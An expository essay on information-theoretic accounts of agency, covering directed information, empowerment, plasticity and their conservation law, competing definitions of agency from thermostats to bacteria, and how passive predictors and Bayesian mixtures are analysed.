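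**(c) A deterministic policy in the same environment.** The environment still copies the action with probability 0.9, but the system now emits the opposite of its last observation, starting from a fixed first action. Once the effect of the first action has worn off, the mutual information between an action and the next observation is again 0.531 bits. The directed information from actions to observations is zero because, as in case (a), the earlier observations already determine the action. Yet the system has as much influence as in case (b). If an experimenter sets the action, the chance that the next observation is a 1 is 0.1 after a 0 and 0.9 after a 1.

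The table below gives the long-run figures, with information in bits per step. The last column assumes that the previous observation was a 1.

| Case | Action and next observation | Actions to observations | Observations to actions | Chance of a 1 if we set the action to 0 or to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Forecaster | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.9 or 0.9 |
| (b) Random actions | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.1 or 0.9 |
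| (c) Opposite of last observation | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.1 or 0.9 |

Actions and observations are equally correlated in all three cases, so correlation can suggest influence where there is none, as in case (a). Directed information avoids this error but does not detect the influence in case (c).

An active system and a passive one can produce records with the same statistics, so no formula for analysing records can always tell them apart. Suppose a system in the copying environment always repeats its last observation. The system is active and the forecaster is passive, but after the first step their records have the same statistics, because in both, each action equals the last observation and each observation equals the latest action nine times in ten. Similarly, case (c) gives the same kind of record as a passive forecaster who watches a source that changes nine times in ten and predicts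 a change every time. To distinguish the two, the investigator has to break the rule that ties actions to past observations, at least occasionally, and see whether later observations change.

Directed information from one sequence to another can also be positive when the first has no influence on the second. In an example from Tsur and colleagues, $X$ is a sequence of fair coin tosses and $Y$ runs one step ahead of it, so that $Y_i = X_{i+1}$. Over $n$ steps, the directed information is $n-1$ bits from $Y$ to $X$ and zero from $X$ to $Y$. Tsur and colleagues describe this as a causal flow from $Y$ to $X$. But if $X$ were official lottery results and $Y$ were somebody reading them out a minute earlier from a leaked list, silencing the reader would not change the results.

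In the formal model of an agent and its environment, a policy depends only on the history and its own coin tosses, so a positive value always means that the actions affect the observations. In real records, the value can easily be positive without any such effect, as with the forecaster who smells rain but doesn't log it.

Some common measures add another source of error by using only part of the past. *Transfer entropy*, used in neuroscience and economics, resembles directed information but includes only a fixed number of past steps. Suppose each bit from a source matches the bit two steps earlier with probability 0.9, and a forecaster predicts each bit by announcing the one from two steps earlier. If the calculation includes only one past observation, the forecaster appears to have 0.531 bits of influence per step. With two past observations, the result is correctly zero. *Granger causality*,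 which comes from econometrics, tests whether the past of one series improves predictions of another when the rest of the recorded past is already used. It misses the influence in case (c) too, because the actions there don't improve any prediction.

### Empowerment

Instead of measuring the information that a system's actions happen to carry, we can ask how much they could carry under the best policy for the purpose. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced this quantity in 2005 and called it *empowerment*. In the form that David Abel and colleagues give in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, it is

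$$\max_{p(a_{1:n})} I(A_{1:n};\, O_n),$$

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing a sequence of $n$ actions in advance, perhaps at random.

Csaky shows that if the environment is deterministic and its starting state is known, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the system can reach. For example, a robot on a large grid that moves one cell north, south, east or west at each step can end up in nine different cells after two steps, so its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. In a corner, where a move into a wall leaves it in place, it can reach only six cells and has 2.58 bits.

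A system that plans all its actions in advance can't respond to what it sees on the way. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, therefore allowed policies that use feedback, and replaced mutual information with directed information:

$$\max_{\pi} I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}).$$

Feedback makes a difference in the following example. A machine has a lamp and two levers. At each step, a fair coin toss decides which lever will work, and a sign shows the result before the system moves one lever up or down. Moving the working lever up turns the lamp on, and moving it down turns the lamp off. If the system moves the other lever, another coin toss sets the lamp. A system that plans its moves in advance picks the working lever only half the time, so it can send at most half a bit per step to the lamp. A system that reads the sign can pick the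 working lever every time and send a full bit.

The two formulas also differ in how many observations they include. The 2005 formula includes only the last one, so in the copying environment it gives 0.531 bits for any number of steps, while Capdepuy's gives 5.31 bits over ten steps. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* includes a proof that the two agree for systems that plan in advance, but the proof works only if the 2005 formula includes all $n$ observations.

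Maximizing over policies gives the right answer in all three binary cases. The forecaster's source does not respond to announcements, so the empowerment is zero. In the copying environment, no policy can exceed 0.531 bits per step, because the next observation has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0.469 bits always remain once the action is known. The coin-tossing policy of case (b) reaches that limit, and the system in case (c) could reach it by changing its policy.

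More generally, an agent is passive over $n$ steps exactly when its empowerment is zero under Capdepuy's definition, provided the maximum is taken over all policies. If the agent is passive, its actions never carry information about the next observation. If it is active, there is a first step at which two action sequences, after the same possible observations, give different probabilities for the next observation. A policy that gives every action some chance at every step can produce either sequence, so its directed information is positive. Random actions, like those chosen by the coin in step 3 of the test, are therefore enough to detect influence, and we don't need to find the best policy.

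Capdepuy distinguished this potential influence from the actual influence a system has under a particular policy. In case (c), the potential influence is 0.531 bits per step and the actual influence is zero. We can't determine the potential influence from a record of case (c), so we need either a trustworthy model of the environment or an experiment.

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about, not how much they matter. Somebody who controls eight lamps that serve no purpose has 8 bits, while somebody who decides whether to open a dam has 1. Empowerment is also separate from knowledge. Csaky shows that a system with no empowerment can identify every bit of a hidden quantity, and that a system can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still learn nothing about it.

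### Plasticity and the conservation law

Abel and colleagues use *plasticity* to mean the influence in the other direction, from a system's observations to its later actions. They define it as the directed information $I(O \to A)$ and take the largest value when they compare several environments. A system that always does the same thing, or that follows a timetable whatever it sees, has zero plasticity.

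Plasticity is defined only in terms of behaviour, although the word suggests learning. A one-state machine that copies each random observation into its next action has the highest possible plasticity but never learns anything. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) therefore proposes that researchers report plasticity alongside a measure of how much the system's internal settings change.

The two directed informations always add up to the mutual information between the complete sequences:

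$$I(A_{1:n}; O_{1:n}) = I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) + I(O_{1:n-1} \to A_{1:n}).$$

Massey proved this *conservation law* in 2005 with P. C. Massey. To see why it holds, we start with a record of $t-1$ actions and $t-1$ observations. Adding the next action raises the mutual information between actions and observations by $I(O_{1:t-1}; A_t \mid A_{1:t-1})$, the next term of the sum from observations to actions. Adding the next observation then raises it by $I(A_{1:t}; O_t \mid O_{1:t-1})$, the next term of the sum from actions to observations. Every increase is a term in one of the two sums, so the two sums add up to the total mutual information.

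In case (a), the total is only 0.469 bits per step, although each announcement shares 0.531 bits with the next observation. The larger figure treats each pair of bits in isolation, so it includes information that earlier bits already provided. The total flows entirely from observations to actions in (a) and (c), and entirely from actions to observations in (b).

Directed information covers a record from its first step, but one may want to know, say, how much the actions of the first week affect the observations of the fourth. Abel and colleagues extend it to any two intervals. For actions from step $a$ to step $b$ and observations from step $c$ to step $d$, they define

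$$I(A_{a:b} \to O_{c:d}) = \sum_{t=\max(a,c)}^{d} I(A_{a:\min(b,t)};\, O_t \mid A_{1:a-1}, O_{1:t-1}).$$

In the formula, we take the earlier actions as known because an action before the interval might affect both the actions inside it and the later observations. The conservation law can still be proved for any two intervals, once we take as known the actions and observations from before each interval began.

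They also prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, where "empowerment" means the actual influence under a fixed policy. The proof uses the fact that an agent turns histories into actions and an environment turns histories into observations, so either can play the other's part if we swap actions and observations. The information flowing from observations to actions is therefore both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment. For example, if Alice and Bob play poker and each one's actions are the other's observations, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

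This equality follows almost directly from the definitions, but it also lets us describe a passive agent as one whose environment has zero plasticity, whatever policy the agent follows.

### A limit on the sum

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, so the conservation law puts a limit on the two flows together. If there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and $|\mathcal{O}|$ possible observations, then over $n$ steps

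$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) + I(O_{1:n-1} \to A_{1:n}) \le n \min(\log_2|\mathcal{A}|,\, \log_2|\mathcal{O}|).$$

Abel and colleagues multiply by $b-a$ in their limit for an interval from $a$ to $b$, but such an interval contains $b-a+1$ steps. Their version would make the limit for a single step zero, which case (b) would exceed.

A mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered from 0 to $n$ illustrates the trade-off between controlling future inputs and learning from them. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in its own room. In room $i$, the lever determines the light at the next step with probability $i/n$, and otherwise a fair coin does. In room 0, the mouse has no control over the light and learns the most from it. In room $n$, it has full control and learns nothing from the light that it didn't already know from its own actions.

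Suppose the lever has an "on" and an "off" position and $n$ is 10. In room 8, the light matches the lever with probability $0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9$, so this room is the copying environment from cases (b) and (c). A mouse that stays there can have at most 0.531 bits of empowerment and 0.469 bits of plasticity per step. It gets the maximum empowerment and no plasticity if it moves the lever at random, and the maximum plasticity and no actual empowerment if it always sets the lever opposite to the light. In room 0, the maximums are 0 bits of empowerment and 1 bit of plasticity, and in room 10 they are reversed.

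A policy designed to maximize either plasticity or empowerment may therefore give up the other. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, developed a method for finding policies with high plasticity. They tried it in an environment with two states, where the action determines the next state in one and has no effect in the other. The policy with the highest plasticity was deterministic, and its actual empowerment was zero. The policy with the highest empowerment chose at random in both states. In another test, the program could enter a room where every move led to a random place or a room where it could control where it went, and it headed for the random one. Lucas and Precup call the work preliminary, and their method maximizes a step-by-step quantity that doesn't always agree with the directed information.

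A system can't have maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment at once, but it can have plenty of each. A system that reads the sign on the two-lever machine and then moves the working lever up or down at random has about 1 bit per step of plasticity and 1 bit of empowerment. It has four possible actions and four possible observations, so the two together are limited to 2 bits per step, which this system splits equally. The limit applies only when both are measured over the same intervals. Over a longer period, a system can spend some of its time mainly watching and some mainly acting.

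The limit can be lower if actions and observations share a narrow connection. Csaky proves that if everything linking the two sequences passes through a channel that carries at most $b$ bits in total, the two flows add up to at most $b$ bits. For example, if a remote vehicle's commands and camera pictures use the same radio link, sending more of one leaves less room for the other.

### Deterministic environments

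Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their definition, every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. In such an environment, past actions determine all past observations. The observations therefore add no information once the actions are known, so every term in the sum is zero.

Plasticity and actual empowerment can both be zero even when the loop between a system and its environment is closed. This was true of the trained dog with the rewired lever, which got no food at the bell after a press. What the dog did at each bell depended on whether food came with it, but its plasticity was zero because the environment followed a fixed rule. Its actual empowerment was also zero because the dog was deterministic.

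Here, a deterministic environment hides the influence of observations on actions, just as a deterministic policy hid the influence of actions on observations in case (c). In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel writes that splitting information into two directions is "less powerful than a full causal language".

One of the paper's two workarounds is to measure how observations influence the agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. An agent that can remember only five observations may find a deterministic environment unpredictable. But if the agent is also deterministic and both start from known states, only one history is possible, so any measure of this kind will be zero unless the probabilities represent someone's ignorance.

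The other option is to consider a set of environments that an experimenter could create by intervening, and take the highest plasticity among them. If every environment in the set is deterministic, plasticity is zero in each, so the highest value is also zero. To get a positive value, the experimenter has to choose between the environments at random while the agent is running. For example, the dog's plasticity becomes positive if a coin toss before each bell decides whether it gets food.

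## Whether influence over future inputs is enough for agency

A heater on a timer affects every later reading of its own thermometer, so it is active, but few people would call it an agent. It doesn't respond to the readings, it has no goal of its own, and it wouldn't change its schedule if a fault made it cool the room instead of warming it. Researchers have proposed each of these missing features as what separates agents from other active systems.

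### Five definitions

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* speculates that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero, which is the least demanding definition. It is plausible only if both terms refer to potential influence, because a deterministic policy makes actual empowerment zero and a deterministic environment makes actual plasticity zero. Applying the definition therefore requires checking whether setting the outputs by hand would change the inputs (empowerment) and whether setting the inputs by hand would change the outputs (plasticity).

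Franklin and Graesser also require that the system act in pursuit of its own agenda. The agenda can be an evolved drive or a goal built in by a designer, so even a thermostat has one, which is to keep the hall at the set temperature. They expected their definition to fail "around the edges" and thought it covered too large a class of agents to be useful without further conditions.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) criticizes most definitions for relying on words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. It requires an agent to maintain its own boundary with its surroundings (individuality), be the source of its activity (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity by norms that come from its own organization (normativity). A person with Parkinson's disease maintains a boundary and produces the tremors, but the tremors serve no norm, so they aren't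 actions. A kitten warmed by its mother has a norm, because it can survive only within a certain range of temperatures, but the mother is the source of the activity.

They then describe a kind of system that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes that would each run down without the others, and it adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep the network going. A living cell is the clearest example, but they don't require the system to be alive. They suggest that social habits or patterns of brain activity might also form such networks.

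*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. In its main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe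 were wider, so it isn't an agent.

A policy in the full sense never changes, so "adapting the policy" needs a narrower meaning here. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the trial many times under each set of conditions and comparing the mouse's choices once its behaviour has settled.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A system counts as an agent to the extent that this strategy works better than describing its mechanism. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They compute the probability $M_d$ of the system's outputs on the assumption that it is a "device", which follows some rule from inputs to outputs, and the probability $M_g$ on the assumption that it pursues some goal, with occasional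 mistakes. If the two assumptions start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

They tried this on a grid with four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move according to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. Suppose the system is already facing east and moves ten cells in a straight line towards the red balloon, without reaching it. Their formulas give $M_d = 1/286$ and $M_g$ at least $1/44$, so the probability that the system is an agent is at least 86%. If each of the ten steps instead takes it farther from all four balloons, the probability is below 3%.

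A machine that can only move east could get either result, depending on where the balloons are. Kenton and colleagues raise this kind of objection, arguing that the method is based only on what a system does, so it can misclassify behaviour that happens to serve a goal as behaviour aimed at that goal.

### Five cases

In the table below, the forecaster is a program rather than a person. An asterisk marks a verdict that the definition's proponents give, or that Orseau and colleagues attribute to Dennett. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions.

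| Case | Influence both ways | Influence and an agenda | Self-maintenance and norms | Adapts to consequences | Goals help prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes* | No | Not alone*; yes with its designers* | Borderline* |
| River cutting its bed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Heater on a timer | No* | No | No | Not alone; yes with whoever sets it | Usually no |
| Weather forecaster | No | No | No | Yes, if it adapts to how people score it | Yes, if it is complicated |
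| Bacterium swimming up a gradient | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes with evolution; perhaps alone | Yes |

Accounts of agency disagree about the thermostat. It fails the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues because it doesn't maintain itself, and the temperature it aims for matters to the householder rather than to the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues say that Dennett regards it as the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. They themselves place it on a "knife edge", because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

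If somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the hall, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the hall was too cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They reach the same conclusion about a policy that a computer learned by trial and error, if the learning stops after training.

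They consider it an important insight that simple systems often get their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But the process that creates an artefact usually includes people. The heater on a timer also passes the test once we include the householder who sets it, since the householder would choose different hours if the heating had a different effect. This may only show that the householder is an agent.

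Some very simple machines pass the test on their own, such as the two-state machine that chooses between two levers. If the food moves permanently to the other lever, the machine soon settles there. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo fails once its training is over, although it plays well even without searching ahead. The network has a stronger claim to agency under the intentional stance because, as Orseau and colleagues point out, a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

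The river meets only the minimal definition. If we treat the water as the system, the bed shapes the flow, and the flow reshapes the bed for later water. But the river has no agenda, either evolved or built in. It would erode a bank in the same way even if doing so drained it into a cave. If we say that it "wants to reach the sea", we can predict roughly where it ends up but not where it bends, much as "wanting to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola.

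The river comes closer to meeting the individuality condition, because the flow keeps open the channel that holds it together. But the water doesn't adjust anything to preserve the channel, and it can't fail at anything. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes agents as systems in which goals take the place of equilibria, and norms the place of laws. By that description, a river that has settled into a stable slope has reached an equilibrium but not a goal.

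The bacterium has a stronger claim to agency. It senses whether the concentration of a nutrient is rising or falling, and this affects how it swims, which affects the concentration it senses next. It needs the nutrient to stay alive, so it can succeed or fail by a standard that no observer gave it. If the nutrient became poisonous, natural selection would presumably change how later generations swim. A single bacterium might also change how it swims during its lifetime if its swimming depends on how well its metabolism is running, as in the case Barandiaran and colleagues chose.

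### If the thermostat is an agent, so is the hall

The minimal definition has a more general problem than the river case. Agent and environment are interchangeable in the formal model, and each one's plasticity is the other's empowerment. If a system's plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, so are its environment's. The definition therefore counts both as agents or neither. It can't count the thermostat as an agent without also counting the hall, or a mouse without also counting its maze.

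This result is right for the poker players Alice and Bob, who are both agents, but poor for a definition meant to separate agents from everything else.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) accepts the symmetry and treats agency as a way of describing an interaction. Physicists often describe what happens if an agent acts on a system, but we can restate any such claim as one about the system interacting with something in that way. A gas shrinks in the same way whether a person compresses it with a piston or wind drives it down a mountain. The agent is whichever system's physical links we leave out of the description. We may treat the thermostat as the agent when we ask how the hall warms up, and the hall as the agent when we ask why the thermostat switched on. This removes the contradiction, but it gives up on sorting systems into agents and non-agents.

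*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) counts a physical system as an agent only if it builds a model of its surroundings and uses that model in later interactions, so not every interacting system is an agent. The hall would fail this test because no model of the thermostat guides how it cools. An ordinary thermostat might also fail, depending on what counts as a model.

Barandiaran and colleagues grant that the physical coupling between a system and its environment is symmetrical, and look for the asymmetry elsewhere. They first consider whether the agent is the side that supplies the energy, but this doesn't work for a gliding bird. They then consider whether statistics could identify the side with more influence, but a person who dives off a cliff is hard to distinguish this way from one who falls, because their movements differ physically only for a split second.

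Their own answer is that an agent changes the conditions under which the interaction takes place. Let $S$ be the state of the agent, $E$ the state of the environment and $Q$ the conditions that govern how they affect each other:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q.$$

The equations for $S$ and $E$ treat both sides alike, but the equation for $\Delta p$ gives changes in some of the conditions, $p$, that depend on the agent's state alone during a limited period $T$. When the diver pushes off from the cliff, a few muscle movements change the conditions from contact with solid ground to free fall. Gravity and air resistance then largely determine the diver's motion.

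This distinguishes diving from falling, but it doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a hall. A door that blows open changes how the hall and the thermostat affect each other, and a flood that bursts a river's bank changes the conditions under which the water and the land interact. Barandiaran and colleagues say only that the environment "typically" doesn't make such changes, while an agent makes them systematically and repeatedly. A river that floods every spring also makes them repeatedly, so they need the condition about norms as well to exclude it.

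A goal breaks the symmetry in the other definitions too. Franklin and Graesser can count the thermostat as an agent and exclude the hall because the hall has no agenda. The credit in Hutter's model breaks the symmetry in the same way. Without a goal or something similar, two-way influence can't be sufficient for agency unless we count halls and mazes as agents. This objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that two-way influence is necessary.

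### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

If goals separate agents from their environments, we need a way to decide which systems have goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers who proposed the minimal definition, argues that nobody can decide this, or any other part of agency, from the system alone. The paper starts from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but separates having a goal from adapting behaviour to pursue it, which gives four properties. On this account, an observer has to make a choice before judging whether a system has each property. A system is an agent only if it has all four, so whether it counts as one depends on all these choices, which together form a *reference frame*.

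The observer first has to choose a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, and we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The choice can change which policy is best for the agent.

The observer has to choose which causes to include when deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we can describe falling as something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on such a choice. For example, if the model leaves out the cheese, the method labels the mouse's position as the mouse's goal.

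Almost any behaviour fits some goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal. Abel and colleagues say the observer needs an extra principle to rule out such goals, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help prediction.

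Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. A system that maps each input to a fixed output is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if only changes in the mapping count.

Abel and colleagues do not formally define a reference frame or prove their claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest, following Dennett, that one might choose the frame that predicts or explains best. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets the intentional stance similarly, roughly as the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. It also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their calculation only on small grids.

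One reply to the symmetry objection is that agency depends on the frame. In one frame, keeping the hall near 19 degrees counts as a goal and losing heat through the walls does not, so only the thermostat is an agent. But another frame could count keeping the thermostat running as the hall's goal, which would make the hall an agent. The reply succeeds only if some frames are better than others, a question Abel and colleagues leave open.

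*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a frame, it is a property of perspective and not an objective feature of a system. It proposes to rank systems by how they process information and to allow agency only in the highest of three classes. The objection is hasty, because a quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective within it. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are facts. However, physics has a rule for converting one figure into the other, and Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency.

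Barandiaran and colleagues have a stronger objection to the claim about boundaries. They argue that if an agent needs an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, then that observer, also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. Their individuality condition therefore requires the system to define its own boundary, as a cell does by building and repairing its membrane. Abel and colleagues restate this as the weaker condition that the system has a boundary. Even if an observer could draw a boundary around a cell in many places, the cell may still define its own.

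Even so, an observer looking for self-maintaining networks has to decide which processes to examine and how much dependence is enough. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves expect to find several overlapping networks in one animal, such as its metabolism and its immune system. Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that verdicts on agency depend on these choices. Their claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing, since some may be much better than others for a given purpose.

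### Whether a pure predictor can be an agent

Influence over later inputs is not sufficient for agency under any of the five definitions. The heater on a timer has that influence but fails all five, unless we include whoever sets the timer in the system or its timetable happens to look like the pursuit of a goal. The minimal definition requires only that the system also respond to its inputs.

Three of the definitions require influence over future inputs. The minimal definition requires it in the form of empowerment, and Franklin and Graesser include it explicitly. Barandiaran and colleagues define a system's environment as the outside processes that both affect it and are affected by it, so a system that can't influence anything that affects it has no environment to act in. A pure predictor, whose outputs never affect its later inputs, can't be an agent under any of the three. The definitions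 still allow a human forecaster to be an agent when eating or choosing where to look. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency for a particular coupling between a system and its environment, so a person can be an agent in one exchange and not in another.

Kenton and colleagues' definition requires a system's actions to affect something it cares about, whether or not it ever observes the result, so influence over later inputs isn't necessary. The mouse on the ice, for example, makes one choice, and the model contains no observation after it.

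Suppose a forecaster's readings put the chance of rain at 30%, and it loses one point for any wrong forecast. "Dry" has an expected loss of 0.3 points and "rain" of 0.7, so it announces "dry". Then it receives a notice that it will now lose five points for missing rain. The expected loss from "dry" rises to 1.5 points, while that from "rain" stays at 0.7, so it switches to "rain". Its announcements still don't affect the weather or what it reads, but it has adapted its policy because its announcements now affect its score differently. If the model includes the score, this forecaster is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. A fixed program that couldn't use the notice would not be an agent on its own, though its designers might have written it differently if they had known about the new rule.

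They also classify one kind of predictor as an agent. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses these predictions to choose actions. Their method identifies both as agents, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. But the critic is not a pure predictor, because its predictions influence what the actor does and therefore which rewards arrive.

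The intentional stance doesn't require influence over inputs either. Orseau and colleagues' calculation works for any goal that depends on the inputs and outputs, including making correct forecasts. For a forecasting program with millions of adjustable numbers, "it announces the most likely weather" is a much shorter description than a list of those numbers. The comparison slightly favors the short description, because we need a good forecast of our own before we can use it. Orseau and colleagues point out a related problem in one version of their method, which doesn't count planning as part of the agent description, so almost everything may look like an agent. They compensate by giving goals a lower starting probability. If a forecaster always predicts the same weather as today, its rule is already as short as any goal, so treating it as an agent has no advantage.

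## Analysing a passive agent

A pure predictor may or may not count as an agent, but it is much easier to analyse than a system that influences its own inputs.

### What passivity simplifies

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) treats an environment as a channel that predicts observations from actions. If actions and observations are both binary, a complete model of ten steps needs 699,050 probabilities, one for each combination of earlier observations and actions. For a passive agent, 1,023 are enough. This smaller model also stays the same whichever passive agent we study, so we can write it before designing the agent.

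For the same reason, one recorded sequence is enough to score every candidate predictor. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) describes a predictor as a state machine that predicts each symbol before reading it. Running the machine on a fixed sequence gives the number of wrong predictions and the size of its largest state in bits. Every candidate is run on the same symbols, so any difference in scores comes from the candidates.

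A good score on a record doesn't guarantee good predictions afterwards. If 1,024 predictors each guess ten tosses of a fair coin at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right. Any predictor that does is no more likely than the others to get the next toss right.

Passivity can also remove the need to plan. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between an umbrella and sunglasses, with these losses:

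| Choice | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the chance of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1 + 0.2p$ with the umbrella and $p$ with the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better whenever $p$ is above 0.125. The person can make this comparison separately each day, because the total expected loss is a sum of daily terms and today's choice affects only today's term.

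This works only if each day's loss is also independent of earlier actions, a condition that Hutter states separately. Suppose that buying an umbrella that lasts for years means a loss of 2 units, that getting soaked means a loss of 1 unit, and that the chance of rain is one half on each of the next ten days. Going without an umbrella for a day has an expected loss of 0.5 units, so someone who considers only the current day never buys one and expects to lose 5 units in all. Buying it on the first day reduces the total loss to 2 units, so this person needs to plan ahead even though they can't influence the weather.

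### Predicting with a mixture of hypotheses

Suppose we have $N$ hypotheses about the source of the observations. One of them is true, but we don't know which. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ gives a probability to every possible sequence. A *Bayesian mixture* with equal prior weights averages these probabilities:

$$\xi(o_{1:n}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nu_i(o_{1:n}).$$

Its prediction for the next symbol is $\xi(o_t \mid o_{<t}) = \xi(o_{1:t})/\xi(o_{<t})$. We get the same prediction if we keep a weight for each hypothesis and take the weighted average of their predictions. After each observation, we multiply each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave that observation, then rescale the weights so they add to 1.

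We measure the quality of a prediction by its *logarithmic loss*, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2, and 10 bits for 1/1,024. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so their losses add up to $-\log_2 \xi(o_{1:n})$.

Now let $\mu$ be the true hypothesis. It is one of the terms in the average, and no term is negative, so $\xi(o_{1:n}) \ge \mu(o_{1:n})/N$. Taking logarithms gives

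$$-\log_2 \xi(o_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 \mu(o_{1:n}) + \log_2 N.$$

The mixture therefore loses at most $\log_2 N$ bits more than a predictor that knew the source from the start. This difference is its *excess loss*, or regret. With 1,024 hypotheses it is at most 10 bits, whether the sequence has a hundred symbols or a billion. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds 1 bit to this bound. The derivation works for any hypothesis in place of $\mu$, so the mixture also loses at most $\log_2 N$ bits more than the hypothesis that best fits the record.

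For example, suppose one hypothesis is that each bit matches the previous one with probability 0.9, and the other is that it matches with probability 0.1. The first is true, and the next three bits all match. The mixture gives these matches probabilities of 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, while the true hypothesis gives 0.9 each time. The excess losses are 0.848, 0.134 and 0.016 bits, which total 0.998 bits, just under the limit of $\log_2 2 = 1$.

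The limit applies to the total loss, so the mixture can still be badly wrong at a particular step. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) shows this with two hypotheses: a fair coin, and a source that always gives heads. If the coin is fair but lands heads ten times in a row, the mixture gives tails a probability of 1/2,050 on the next toss. If that toss is a tail, the mixture's loss is about 11 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knew that the coin was fair. But the mixture's loss over the ten heads was about 9 bits lower than that person's, so its total excess is exactly 1 bit.

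If every hypothesis predicts one definite sequence, the number of errors is also limited. The mixture guesses the symbol with the most weight, so each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, it can make at most ten errors. Hutter shows that this limit is the best possible in general. For example, if the hypotheses are 1,024 sequences, one for each way of choosing the first ten bits, then whatever rule a predictor follows, one of the sequences contradicts all ten of its first guesses.

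If the source is random, even a predictor that knows its probabilities makes some number of errors, on average $E$. Hutter proves that the mixture of $N$ hypotheses makes at most $2\ln N + 2\sqrt{E \ln N}$ more on average. With 1,024 hypotheses and $E = 1{,}000$, that is about 180. This bound grows with the length of the sequence, although the excess logarithmic loss never exceeds 10 bits. When two symbols are almost equally likely, a tiny mistake about their probabilities can change the guess.

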